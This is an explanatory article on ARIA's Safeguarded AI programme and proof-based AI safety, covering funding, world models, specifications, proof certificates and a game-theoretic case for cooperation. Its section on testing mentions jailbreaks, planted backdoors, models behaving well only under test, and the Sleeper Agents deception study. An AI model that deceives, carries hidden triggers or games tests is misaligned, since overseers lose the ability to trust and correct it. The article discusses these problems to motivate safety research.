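# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and state funding for proof-based AI safety

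## The agency, the programme and the ideas needed to follow them

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. By May 2024 ARIA had committed £59m to the programme. It aimed to show that an AI system could help run an electricity grid or a supply chain with a mathematical proof that it would stay within agreed safety limits. Most machine-learning researchers, including most of those working on safety, studied trained models by experiment and did little work on such proofs.

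The programme's founder, Dalrymple (2024), wrote in its launch document, *Safeguarded AI*, that "very little R&D effort" was going into quantitative guarantees about deployed systems, even compared with AI safety as a whole. He had a reason to find the field neglected, since an ARIA programme has to aim at something unlikely to happen without ARIA's money.

### ARIA and its programme directors

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law on 24 February 2022. The section that establishes ARIA came into force on 25 January 2023, according to Parliament's annotated text, and ARIA's first accounts begin on the same day. The Act allows ARIA to do research itself or pay others to do it, and explicitly tolerates failure. Parliament also exempted the agency from freedom of information law, so much of what outsiders know about its programmes comes from ARIA's own publications.

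The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors ARIA and funds it through an annual grant. DSIT (2025) planned £220m for ARIA in the financial year 2026–27, £300m in each of the next two years and £400m in 2029–30, or £1,220m in all. DSIT's later budget memorandum for 2026–27 has the same £220m figure. UK Research and Innovation, which runs the country's research councils, gets about forty times as much as ARIA.

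ARIA's spending started slowly. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026), the agency spent £30.7m in 2024–25, only £16.5m of it on research and development, and £152.3m in 2025–26. It had 15 programmes by the end of 2025–26. The £59m pledged to Safeguarded AI was large compared with ARIA's early spending, even spread over several years.

ARIA hires programme directors to decide what to fund, whereas a research council typically asks a panel of other researchers to score proposals. Each director picks an area that looks important and underexplored (an "opportunity space" in ARIA's terms), writes a programme thesis explaining what the programme bets on and what it will fund, and then chooses the people to carry it out, whom ARIA calls Creators. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, writes in the annual report that directors also need the freedom to stop projects and redirect their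 money. This arrangement is called the ARPA model, after the American defence research agency that began it. Proposals to the first Safeguarded AI call still went through an assessment, and shortlisted applicants could then expect to meet the programme director before the final selection.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes Safeguarded AI as the agency's second programme. Its first director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He moved to an advisory role in 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, his successor is Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme as its technical specialist since before it began. The second version of the programme thesis, by Ammann (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026.

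The programme's aim had changed by December 2026. The version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* online that month describes a programme in which fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer and physical systems, and it asks for bids in cybersecurity. The funding is still £59m, or about £17m a year from the start of work in mid-2024 to its expected finish at the end of 2027. DSIT, by comparison, plans to give £60m a year to the AI Security Institute, the government body best known for testing advanced AI models.

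### Testing a program and proving something about it

The programme depends on a distinction familiar to software engineers. Suppose a bank's app has a routine for moving money between two accounts. The routine reads both balances, subtracts the amount from the sender's, adds it to the receiver's and writes the new balances back. Above all, its programmer wants no transfer to change the total amount of money in the bank.

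To test the routine, she picks pairs of accounts at random, runs ten thousand transfers and compares the totals before and after. They match every time, and the bank releases the app. Then a customer with £200 sends £50 from his account to itself. The routine reads £200 twice, writes £150, and then writes £250 over it, so the bank has created £50. With a million accounts, a random pair has a one-in-a-million chance of naming the same account twice, so the ten thousand tests had about a 1% chance of catching the fault.

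To prove the property, she uses letters in place of numbers. If the balances are *a* and *b* and the amount is *x*, the routine leaves *a* − *x* and *b* + *x*, which add up to *a* + *b* whatever the values. A program that checks proofs will reject this argument, because it holds only if the two accounts are different and nothing in the routine ensures that they are. So she has to add a line that blocks transfers from an account to itself. The program will then accept the proof, which covers every pair of accounts, every balance and every amount.

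The proof does not show that the sender had permission to move the money, because nobody wrote that down as a requirement. It also assumes that no other transfer involves the same accounts while this one is in progress. If that happens in the real bank, money can appear or vanish even though the theorem is true.

Testing is still necessary. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, calls testing crucial for finding failures but says it cannot show that an important class of problems is absent. The programmer in the bank example found the fault through the proof, which required her to account for every case, after her tests had missed it because they covered only some.

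### Specifications, world models and certificates

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a computer can check step by step, that a system meets its specification. The specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. For the bank's routine, it is a single equation, total after equals total before, which refers only to the routine's inputs and outputs.

An AI system that acts on physical equipment needs a specification that covers more than its inputs and outputs. Dalrymple pointed out that a specification confined to these can express some worthwhile properties, such as robustness against inputs deliberately altered to fool a neural network, but no kind of physical safety. Such a specification can require that a controller never issue a command above some limit, but whether the lights stay on depends on the grid. Proving anything about the grid requires a mathematical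 description of its possible states and the rules by which one state leads to another.

That description is the world model. Dalrymple meant it to be explicit mathematics, written in a language that human experts can audit, because every later guarantee assumes that the model is correct. Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase for something different, the internal representation of its surroundings that a neural network learns in training and that nobody can read directly.

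With a world model in place, a specification can refer to events in the world, and it can deal in probabilities. One of Dalrymple's examples sets a limit on the harm that an AI controller causes. In simplified form it is:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have come to harm had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

To work this out, one runs the world model twice under identical conditions, including the same weather and equipment faults, first with the AI in control and then with a controller that does nothing. Harm to a person in the first run counts against the AI only if the same person is unharmed in the second. The limit therefore does not cover people the AI could have saved but did not, and a controller that never does anything passes with a score of zero. A safety specification of this kind needs a second specification that states what counts as doing the job, and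 Dalrymple's plan provided for both.

The guarantee he wanted has a standard form: for every starting condition in a stated family, which may be infinite, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some figure *p*. Such a guarantee still allows for accidents, but it covers every starting condition in the family, whereas testing a model on ten thousand prompts yields a percentage that applies only to those prompts and similar ones.

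A proof certificate is evidence for a claim that a small, trusted program can check, regardless of who or what found it. For example, it takes some effort to find out whether 8,051 is a prime number, but the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 is a certificate that it is not. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, without trusting the person who supplied the equation or knowing how they found it. Engineers use a similar certificate for machines called a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy that keeps falling as a system moves and so shows that the system will settle down. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann treats it as the standard example and adds that neural networks can learn such functions for systems where writing one by hand is hopeless.

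Proof checking is attractive for AI safety because a powerful AI system of uncertain honesty can search for a proof, and the checker will reject a faulty one however persuasive it looks. People still have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model. If the world model leaves out a type of equipment failure, a correct proof will leave it out too. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the proving. The programme spends part of its money on ways for humans to inspect both.

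Dalrymple's plan combined a world model, a specification and a verifier in what he called a gatekeeper, a workflow that lets an AI system act only if a proof shows that the system meets the specification. Researchers outside ARIA pursue the same combination under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

### Legibility to machine learning

Legibility may help explain why so few machine-learning researchers work in this area. Here it means how easily mainstream machine-learning researchers can judge a piece of work by their usual signs, which are experiments on current models, scores on benchmarks (shared sets of problems on which anyone can compare systems), and papers at the field's main conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. These signs save a lot of time, because a reviewer who sees a method raise the score on a familiar benchmark can form a view of it without accepting, or even knowing, the larger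 theory behind it.

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were to produce a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and certificates. Many of the teams work in logic or in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The projects include "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", at Topos Research UK, and "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", at the University of Pisa. A language definition has no accuracy to measure and contains nothing to run on a current model. Its value can be judged only after someone has built a tool on it and used that tool on a real problem, and in the 2024 plan those jobs belonged to separate teams.

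The order of the work added to the difficulty. Machine-learning researchers could have judged one part of Dalrymple's thesis in their usual way. It proposed a controller, trained and tested in simulation, that would outperform uncertified controllers and also come with a proof. But he put the call for theory first and the call for applications second. The machine-learning part came later, and ARIA eventually cancelled it.

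Some projects in the theory portfolio were less remote from machine learning. One concerns methods for verifying neural networks, and another, at the University of Birmingham, develops certificates for systems that behave partly at random. Researchers who verify neural networks run experiments and hold their own competitions, so a machine-learning reviewer would have had some evidence to judge that work by, though less than usual.

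The claim that low legibility kept researchers away needs testing. Dalrymple instead attributed the neglect to a common belief that such guarantees were impossible or impracticable. Somebody who believes this may have understood the work well and concluded that it will fail. If legibility is the main obstacle, critics should complain mostly about missing experiments, and their interest should grow once proofs come with benchmark scores and working software. If they mainly doubt feasibility, they should question how much of the physical world anyone can describe in equations, and a few good benchmark results would change few minds. Each explanation may well be right about different people.

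### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | UK Parliament's Act to create ARIA becomes law |
| 25 January 2023 | The section of the Act that establishes ARIA comes into force |
| February 2024 | Dalrymple publishes the first version of the programme thesis |
| May 2024 | ARIA has £59m behind the programme and its first call, for theory, under way |
| Late 2025 | ARIA announces a shift of effort from machine learning to tools |
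| 20 May 2026 | The second version of the thesis appears, by Ammann as programme director |
| 1 July 2026 | A call from ARIA for cybersecurity projects closes |
| December 2026 | ARIA lists the programme at £59m, with a rolling call for verified security software |

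## The case for proof over testing

Developers mostly check an AI model before release in two ways. In an evaluation, they give the model a fixed set of prompts, sample its answers and count the unsafe ones. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing serious. Dalrymple accepted that both methods uncover real dangers, but argued that a clean result gives little reassurance because users will try prompts that no tester thought of. Users also build "scaffolding", software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, which multiplies the situations a tester would have to cover.

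ChatGPT is the standard example of the limits of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got round the chatbot's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. In some cases even much more testing might not help. Someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect unless testers already know it. A model could also pick up on features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present.

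Dalrymple's thesis claimed that current safety techniques fail "even in combination". He cited as evidence *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to deceive and found that safety training did not remove the deception. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove deliberately trained deception, but it doesn't show how often deception arises unintentionally. When ARIA launched the programme, it made the weaker claim that current techniques were unreliable "in isolation".

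### From a sample to every case

An evaluation uses a finite set of prompts, *Q*, and a threshold, *p*. The model passes if:

average over *q* in *Q* of P(unsafe answer | *q*) ≤ *p*

In the same notation, Dalrymple's guarantee for a family of starting conditions, *I*, is:

for all *C* in *I*: P(unsafe course of events | *C*) ≤ *p*

A "for all" condition (∀ in logic) requires every case to meet the limit, not just the average. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 prompts and a threshold of 0.1% for the average rate of dangerous answers. A model that always gives a dangerous answer to one prompt and never to the others has an average of 0.01%, so it passes, yet anyone who knows that prompt can get the dangerous answer every time. The model would fail the "for all" condition because the probability of harm in that one case is 100%.

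To prove that no failure exists, a tester must try every case, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, or assume something about how the untried cases resemble the tried ones. Dalrymple and Skalse's paper gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles (for 95% confidence, the usual statistical rule gives about three in a million), but only while driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to behave more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold.

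A proof also relies on assumptions, but engineers write them out in the world model. Supporters see this as a large part of proof's advantage over testing, since every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and most leave them unstated.

Dalrymple and colleagues also draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for having a theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge engineers use calculations, generous safety margins and many tests on materials.

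### Where the idea came from

Dalrymple published an early draft of the plan in December 2022, a month before ARIA came into being. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed to separate three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: learning about the world and about what people want, planning, and acting in real time. He thought the plan would work if four hypotheses held:

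- People can build a world model that they understand as well as they understand existing science, and that is accurate enough to guide humanity out of the period of greatest danger from AI.
- There is a set of features, which people can also understand, whose near-absence from the future would make an existential catastrophe unlikely.
- Software can check an AI system's behaviour against both, soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to prefer this route.
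- Designers can limit the system's task to a fixed period, so that it does not lock in permanent arrangements.

If any of these were false, he expected to find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

The world model in this draft was a set of probability distributions, and a plan had to pass under all of them. A harmful plan that looked safe under most of the distributions would still fail if it looked harmful under one. In the comments, davidad addressed the worry that an AI system might learn goals its designers never intended. Researchers have several competing accounts of how that could happen, and he argued that verification doesn't require settling which is right, because it checks what the system would do regardless of why.

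Eric Drexler's similar proposal, *The Open Agency Model* (2023), compares AI systems with large human projects, such as building a factory, in which different people plan, decide, carry out the work and audit it. He argues that merging these roles into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and little benefit. By May 2023, supporters of Dalrymple's draft had published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, which proposed open-source projects on the draft's agenda-setting and modelling parts.

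Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, make the boldest case for proof over testing in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They start from the fact that a proof is much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a 300-line program can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search far easier. If a proof of length *n* takes about 2ⁿ steps to find, a search for one of length 40 takes about a trillion steps, while two searches for proofs of length 20 take about two million in total.

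Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted to build the requirement for proof into machines. A graphics chip would refuse to run a program without a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser would refuse an order without a proof of safety, so a terrorist with a powerful AI system would meet an obstacle at every stage. They also expected the AI systems in use to be mostly ordinary verified code, with neural networks helping to discover the algorithms. Dalrymple instead planned to leave a neural network in control and try to prove things about it.

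Tegmark and Omohundro called proof the "only" path to controllable AI. They based this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This logic is sound for a completely described system, but it gives little indication of how long the proof is. A safe system's shortest safety proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the system is dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but replied that people would then have to act without a guarantee, on evidence that a clever adversary could fake.

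### *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

The paper that gave the agenda its name appeared in May 2024. It grew partly out of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell found they had been working towards similar goals.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" has 17 authors. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, is a pioneer of deep learning, and Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett, Jeannette Wing and Alessandro Abate are known for work on formal verification. Joseph Halpern studies causation and reasoning under uncertainty, Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist and Ding Zhao works on robotics. Only Christian Szegedy listed a frontier AI company, xAI, as his affiliation. Bengio's support shows that a leading machine-learning researcher could understand and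 endorse the agenda, though many of his co-authors already worked with formal models or proofs.

The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system using four mathematical objects. The policy, π, is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model, *m*, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification, ψ, gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range. The authors would ideally like society to decide the acceptable level of risk through public deliberation.

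They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against ones that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
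| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physical law soundly | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
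| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Level 5 and level 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

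According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But the revised thesis of Dalrymple's own programme accepted levels 7 to 9, including methods that are certain to be right only if they run for ever. Much of what the agenda calls a guarantee is therefore weaker than the proof about the bank's routine, which a machine can check in full.

A small error in the world model can greatly weaken a safety guarantee, even if the proof is perfect. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe over *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, that minimum is about 90% over a hundred steps but only 37% over a thousand. The paper presents the formula as a strength because it lowers the stated guarantee to account for doubts about the model. The figures also show why the paper suggests approving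 a system for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the model has failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommended that developers keep testing, as part of a portfolio that ran from cheap evaluations to full proofs. They thought proof had other advantages. Outsiders could debate a published specification, and developers would pay much of the cost only once, since they could check each new system with the same tools. Rival companies or countries could also check one another's certificates without much mutual trust, much as inspections had helped to make nuclear treaties possible.

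### Why rivals might agree to it

A country that insists on proof may lose the AI race to one that does not. Dalrymple's answer was that rival powers could find it rational to take the safe route together if scientists around the world agreed that it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. The programme later stopped counting on that consensus.

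An appendix to his thesis models this as a game between two players, each of whom chooses safe or mainstream AI. If a player wins the race with mainstream AI and it turns out well, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets some fraction of that. If there is an accident, both get 0. A player who chooses safe AI against a mainstream rival almost always loses the race.

Safe AI is worth a share α of what mainstream AI would have been worth. The players spend *T* years earning only a fraction α₀ of the mainstream return, and after that they earn all of it. With an annual discount factor γ, this gives:

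α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Dalrymple discounted the future at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate at the time. With a 10-year wait and an interim return of 16.9%, α is about 66%. He assumed that if both players choose the safe option, the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner, because he envisioned a design that countries would share.

The payoffs below are for the player choosing the row. They assume a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and almost none with safe AI. For illustration, they also assume that the loser keeps a fifth of the winner's value.

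| | Rival goes safe | Rival goes mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Go safe** | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| **Go mainstream** | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the rival goes safe, a player does better by going safe too, so neither gains by breaking an agreement to do so. This makes mutual safety a Nash equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a player whose rival goes mainstream does better by going mainstream. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

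A longer wait lowers α. Once α drops below 50%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by going safe but each gains by defecting. If α drops far enough, both prefer racing even to going safe together. Dalrymple thought people currently expected the safe route to take 30 years and return 3%, which makes α about 23% and leaves the players racing. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would raise α to about 54%, just enough for a stag hunt.

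The conclusion depends mostly on the 50% chance of an accident. An agreement holds roughly when α is greater than the chance that mainstream AI turns out well. With an interim return of 5%, the players can wait about 14 years if the accident risk is 50%, between four and five years if it is 20%, and two years if it is 10%. Dalrymple based the 50% on the argument that the "least confident" position gives each of two possible outcomes half, not on evidence about AI.

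The other assumptions matter less, though some still have a large effect. A safe route that earned nothing along the way would still be acceptable if it took 13 years, so the 5% threshold adds only about one year. If the loser of a safe race kept half of the winner's value instead of 99%, the longest acceptable wait would fall from 14 years to about eight. A lower discount rate can offset a lower accident risk. At a rate of 1%, which Dalrymple used for a separate chart, an accident risk of about 8% would justify waiting ten years.

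A successful demonstration could shorten the expected wait and raise the expected return, but persuading a government that mainstream AI has an even chance of ending in disaster would take a different kind of evidence. Each side would also need to know that the other was complying. A certificate can show that a particular system meets the agreed specification, but it cannot rule out a second system running elsewhere. As one answer, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed chips that would run only certified programs.

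### The argument since 2025

In January 2025 Dalrymple still presented the approach as a way to make highly advanced AI safe. His Future of Life Institute interview, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025), also covered the loss of performance in verified AI and building safety into hardware.

By May 2026 ARIA was putting more weight on speed. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, it offers guarantees for code, control systems and models that AI produces, so that people can safely use AI where it now needs human supervision. It also promises faster work on larger systems, with stronger guarantees than human teams could manage alone. Proof is now meant to relieve human reviewers as well as catch errors that tests would miss. The argument about quantifiers applies most cleanly to software, because a program's definition can state exactly which inputs it accepts. This gives "every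 case" a precise meaning, which is much harder to do for a power grid.

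## How the gatekeeper was meant to work

A guarantee about a power grid needs more parts than a guarantee about a program. In Dalrymple's 2024 design, the work went roughly in this order:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model of the place where the AI system will operate.
2. The people whom the system affects agree on a specification.
3. Engineers train a controller in a way that makes it easy to verify.
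4. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
5. A small program checks the proof, and the controller goes into service only if the proof passes.
6. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller can take over.

The gatekeeper is this whole workflow, although Dalrymple sometimes used the word for an AI system that understands the consequences of another system's actions.

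All the AI systems in the design start as copies of the same frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. Dalrymple's diagram limits the copies that help write world models and specifications to roughly human ability, but allows those that search for proofs or control equipment to be "potentially strongly superhuman". This is probably because people have to review everything the first group writes and might miss a subtle error made by a much cleverer AI, whereas a program can check a proof from any source.

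### Writing the world model

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to balance supply and demand. One assistant asks the operator's engineers how the network behaves. Others read scientific papers, pull figures from spreadsheets and drawings, or fit equations to sensor records. Each assistant proposes changes to a shared model, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. A version control system stores the model's history, and people review every change before it goes in.

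Dalrymple wanted his theory teams to design a language in which other people could list the kinds of things that exist in the world, rather than compile the lists themselves. He cited *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that such lists never end and that researchers should build only general methods for capturing the world's complexity. Differential equations are a familiar example of such a language, since an engineer can use them to describe a pendulum or an epidemic although the mathematics is specific to neither.

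Existing languages suit different systems. Differential equations handle quantities that change smoothly, such as the temperature of a transformer. Markov processes handle random jumps between states, such as a breakdown, and Petri nets handle items that wait for one another, such as parts in a factory. Dalrymple listed nearly twenty such languages. He wanted to unify them because real systems interact. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so an epidemiologist's model may have to feed into a grid engineer's.

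The programme drew on category theory for this because the field studies how things compose. Suppose two teams each model a substation in a different language. They could translate both models into a common language and then connect them, or connect them first and translate the result. A good translation, which mathematicians call a functor, gives the same answer either way, so each team can work on its own part without breaking the whole. Dalrymple's starting point was *Categorical Systems Theory* (2023), a draft book by David Jaz Myers on general rules for connecting systems.

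Dalrymple also hoped that proofs would compose, so that a general theorem might combine a safety proof for each component into one for a whole network. A network of 20 components with ten states each has 10²⁰ joint states, far too many to examine, but the components have only 200 states between them. But a component is usually safe only if its neighbours work as expected, so each proof has to state what it assumes about the neighbours and what it guarantees to them. Researchers at a workshop in December 2023 asked whether category theory could supply the general theorem, and Dalrymple included their question in an appendix of open problems.

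### Probabilities that nobody knows

A grid company with 30 years of records can estimate how often a type of transformer fails. Nobody has such records for how a new kind of battery will age, or for what a hostile hacker will try. Economists call uncertainty that can't be quantified in this way Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely can give contradictory answers. Suppose a repair crew has to drive 60 km and will take between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the crew has a 1/2 chance of arriving within 90 minutes. But the same facts mean that the crew's average speed is between 30 and 60 km/h. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 2/3, because any speed above 40 km/h is enough. A modeller who knows only the range has no basis for choosing between these answers. Dalrymple gave this as the essential reason for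 including unknown probabilities in the language, since some spaces of possibilities have no natural way to spread probability over them.

The usual remedy is to keep a set of probability distributions. *noDice* (2026), a paper on a programming language for such models, explains that each way of settling the unknown choices can produce a different distribution, so a program's meaning has to be a set of them. A safety limit then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

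Modellers also need to carry the set through many chained steps. Computer scientists do this with a monad, which is in effect a rule for feeding the uncertain result of one step into the next. The rule for known probabilities is to multiply and add, while the rule for unknown choices is to collect every possible outcome. These two rules do not combine directly, and researchers have proposed several fixes. *noDice* requires the sets to be convex, which means they contain every mixture of their members. If a set contains a 1% and a 3% chance of a fault, it must also contain 2%, which is the chance of a fault if a coin toss decides between them.

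Dalrymple wanted both kinds of uncertainty "within one monad", and mathematicians had already built a candidate. In *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020), Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli used convex sets of "subdistributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the remainder representing the chance that a process never finishes. According to Dalrymple, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel independently found much the same structure while working purely on AI safety. This part of the theory was therefore well advanced before ARIA funded any of it.

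It still let the order of two lines change a model's meaning, even when the person who wrote them thought of the two events as unrelated. Suppose a model contains a fair coin and an opponent who calls heads or tails. If the opponent calls before the toss, the call is right with probability 1/2. If the opponent calls after seeing the coin, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. In an appendix, Dalrymple calls this dependence on order "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming" and asks whether a better version exists.

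### The specification formula

In full, Dalrymple's limit on the harm that an AI controller causes is:

E over ω∼Ω of [ ∃v: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

S is a slot in the world model that can hold any controller. The symbol ω specifies how everything uncertain turns out, including the weather and every equipment fault, and Ω gives the probabilities of the different possibilities. Once S and ω are fixed, the world model produces a single course of events. In the brackets, ∃v means "there is some person *v*", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the average E is the probability that the AI harms somebody who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing.

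Using the same ω in both runs can change whether the controller passes. Say somebody comes to harm under the AI controller in 300 of a million equally likely scenarios, and in 250 of those a storm would have harmed the same people anyway. The formula counts only the other 50, or 0.005%, and the controller passes. A limit on all harm would count all 300, or 0.03%, and the controller would fail because of the storms.

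The formula also treats one injury and a thousand injuries in the same scenario equally, because it measures only whether anyone is harmed. A controller that saves ten people and injures an eleventh scores worse than one that saves nobody. The limit applies to only one run of the model, so if 10,000 independent runs each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of harm in at least one is about 63%.

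Using "do nothing" as the baseline could let a dangerous controller pass. On a grid that needs constant balancing, doing nothing may cause a blackout that harms many people, and any harm the AI does to those same people is then not counted. The grid's existing control system would be a more sensible baseline. The formula allows this, but somebody has to notice that the change is necessary.

The average over ω also assumes a single known probability distribution, but the language is designed to represent unknown probabilities. With a set of possible distributions, the limit has to apply to the worst of them. In an August 2024 revision, Dalrymple added worst-case reasoning and calculations of regret (how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative) to the operations that a specification language would need. He also pointed to work by Joseph Halpern and colleagues on quantifying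 harm.

The method leaves open who chooses the 10⁻⁴ and who decides what counts as harm. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in this, because a method for making AI systems meet arbitrary specifications works equally well when the specification ignores some of the people affected. The revised plan set aside money for two to four teams of social scientists to develop ways for different groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, find compromises between conflicting aims, and decide whether each system should go into service. The method could also help somebody with harmful aims, so he wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment and most of its algorithms kept secret.

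### Training, proving and checking

Engineers usually train a controller by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over many simulated runs. That improves average performance but can leave rare failures in place, and it often produces a network too complicated to verify. Dalrymple proposed including the verifier in the training loop. When the verifier finds conditions in which the controller breaks the specification, engineers add those conditions to the simulated runs and train again. They can also use the verifier as a "shield" that removes unsafe actions during training. Pruning the network, or training a smaller one to imitate it, may make the proof easier.

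The proofs would mostly concern statements of this form:

for all θ in Θ: P(B at time *t*₁ | A at time *t*₀) lies between *l*(θ) and *u*(θ)

For a grid, A might be that a line is now carrying less than 80% of its capacity, and B that it overloads within the hour. The parameter θ might be the outdoor temperature, and Θ the range of temperatures the guarantee covers. The task is then to show that the chance of an overload stays below *u*(θ) at every temperature in that range.

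Engineers already had many kinds of certificate for such claims, each suited to certain systems. Dalrymple wanted one certificate language that would accept as many of these as possible, to give an AI system the most freedom in building an argument. Logical reasoning would divide an infinite range of states into a finite number of regions, and the AI would then find a suitable certificate for each region.

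The checker was to be small and itself formally verified. If a proof was faulty, the checker would return a counterexample or an error message so the AI could correct the proof and try again. For rivals who want to check one another's results, Dalrymple suggested zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He noted that these still require a lot of computation.

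The proof treats a neural network as a mathematical function of exact numbers, but the computer running it rounds those numbers. Dalrymple listed software that would turn a verified network into a program with high assurance of computing the same function, but only as a "stretch goal". Without such software, the guarantee also depends on the rounding being harmless.

### How a certificate limits a probability

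The certificates most relevant to this plan are supermartingales, quantities whose expected value after the next step is never higher than their current value. A gambler's money in a casino is an example, since every bet loses a little on average. If the gambler arrives with £10 and cannot borrow, the chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most 1%. A higher chance would make the average final amount more than £10, which is impossible when every bet loses money on average.

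To show that a physical system is safe, control engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function V of the system's state that behaves like the gambler's money. V must never be negative, must be small where the system starts and large wherever it is unsafe, and its expected value must never rise.

Suppose a machine's controller keeps a risk level between 0 and 10. At each step the level goes up by 1 with probability 1/3 and down by 1 with probability 2/3. Level 10 is unsafe, and the run ends safely if the level reaches 0. The machine starts at level 3, and its operator wants a limit on the chance that it ever reaches 10.

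Let V(x) = 2^(x−10). This equals 1 at level 10 and halves with every level below that. A step up doubles V and a step down halves it, so from any level between 1 and 9 the expected value after the next step is:

(1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2) × V(x) = (2/3 + 1/3) × V(x) = V(x)

The expected value of V never changes, so at the end of the run it is still V(3) = 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. V is 1 for every run that finishes at level 10 and is never negative, so the chance of reaching level 10 is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%.

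The exact figure is slightly lower because runs that finish at level 0 also contribute V(0) = 1/1024. If P is the chance of reaching level 10, then P + (1 − P)/1024 = 1/128, which gives P = 7/1023, or about 0.7%.

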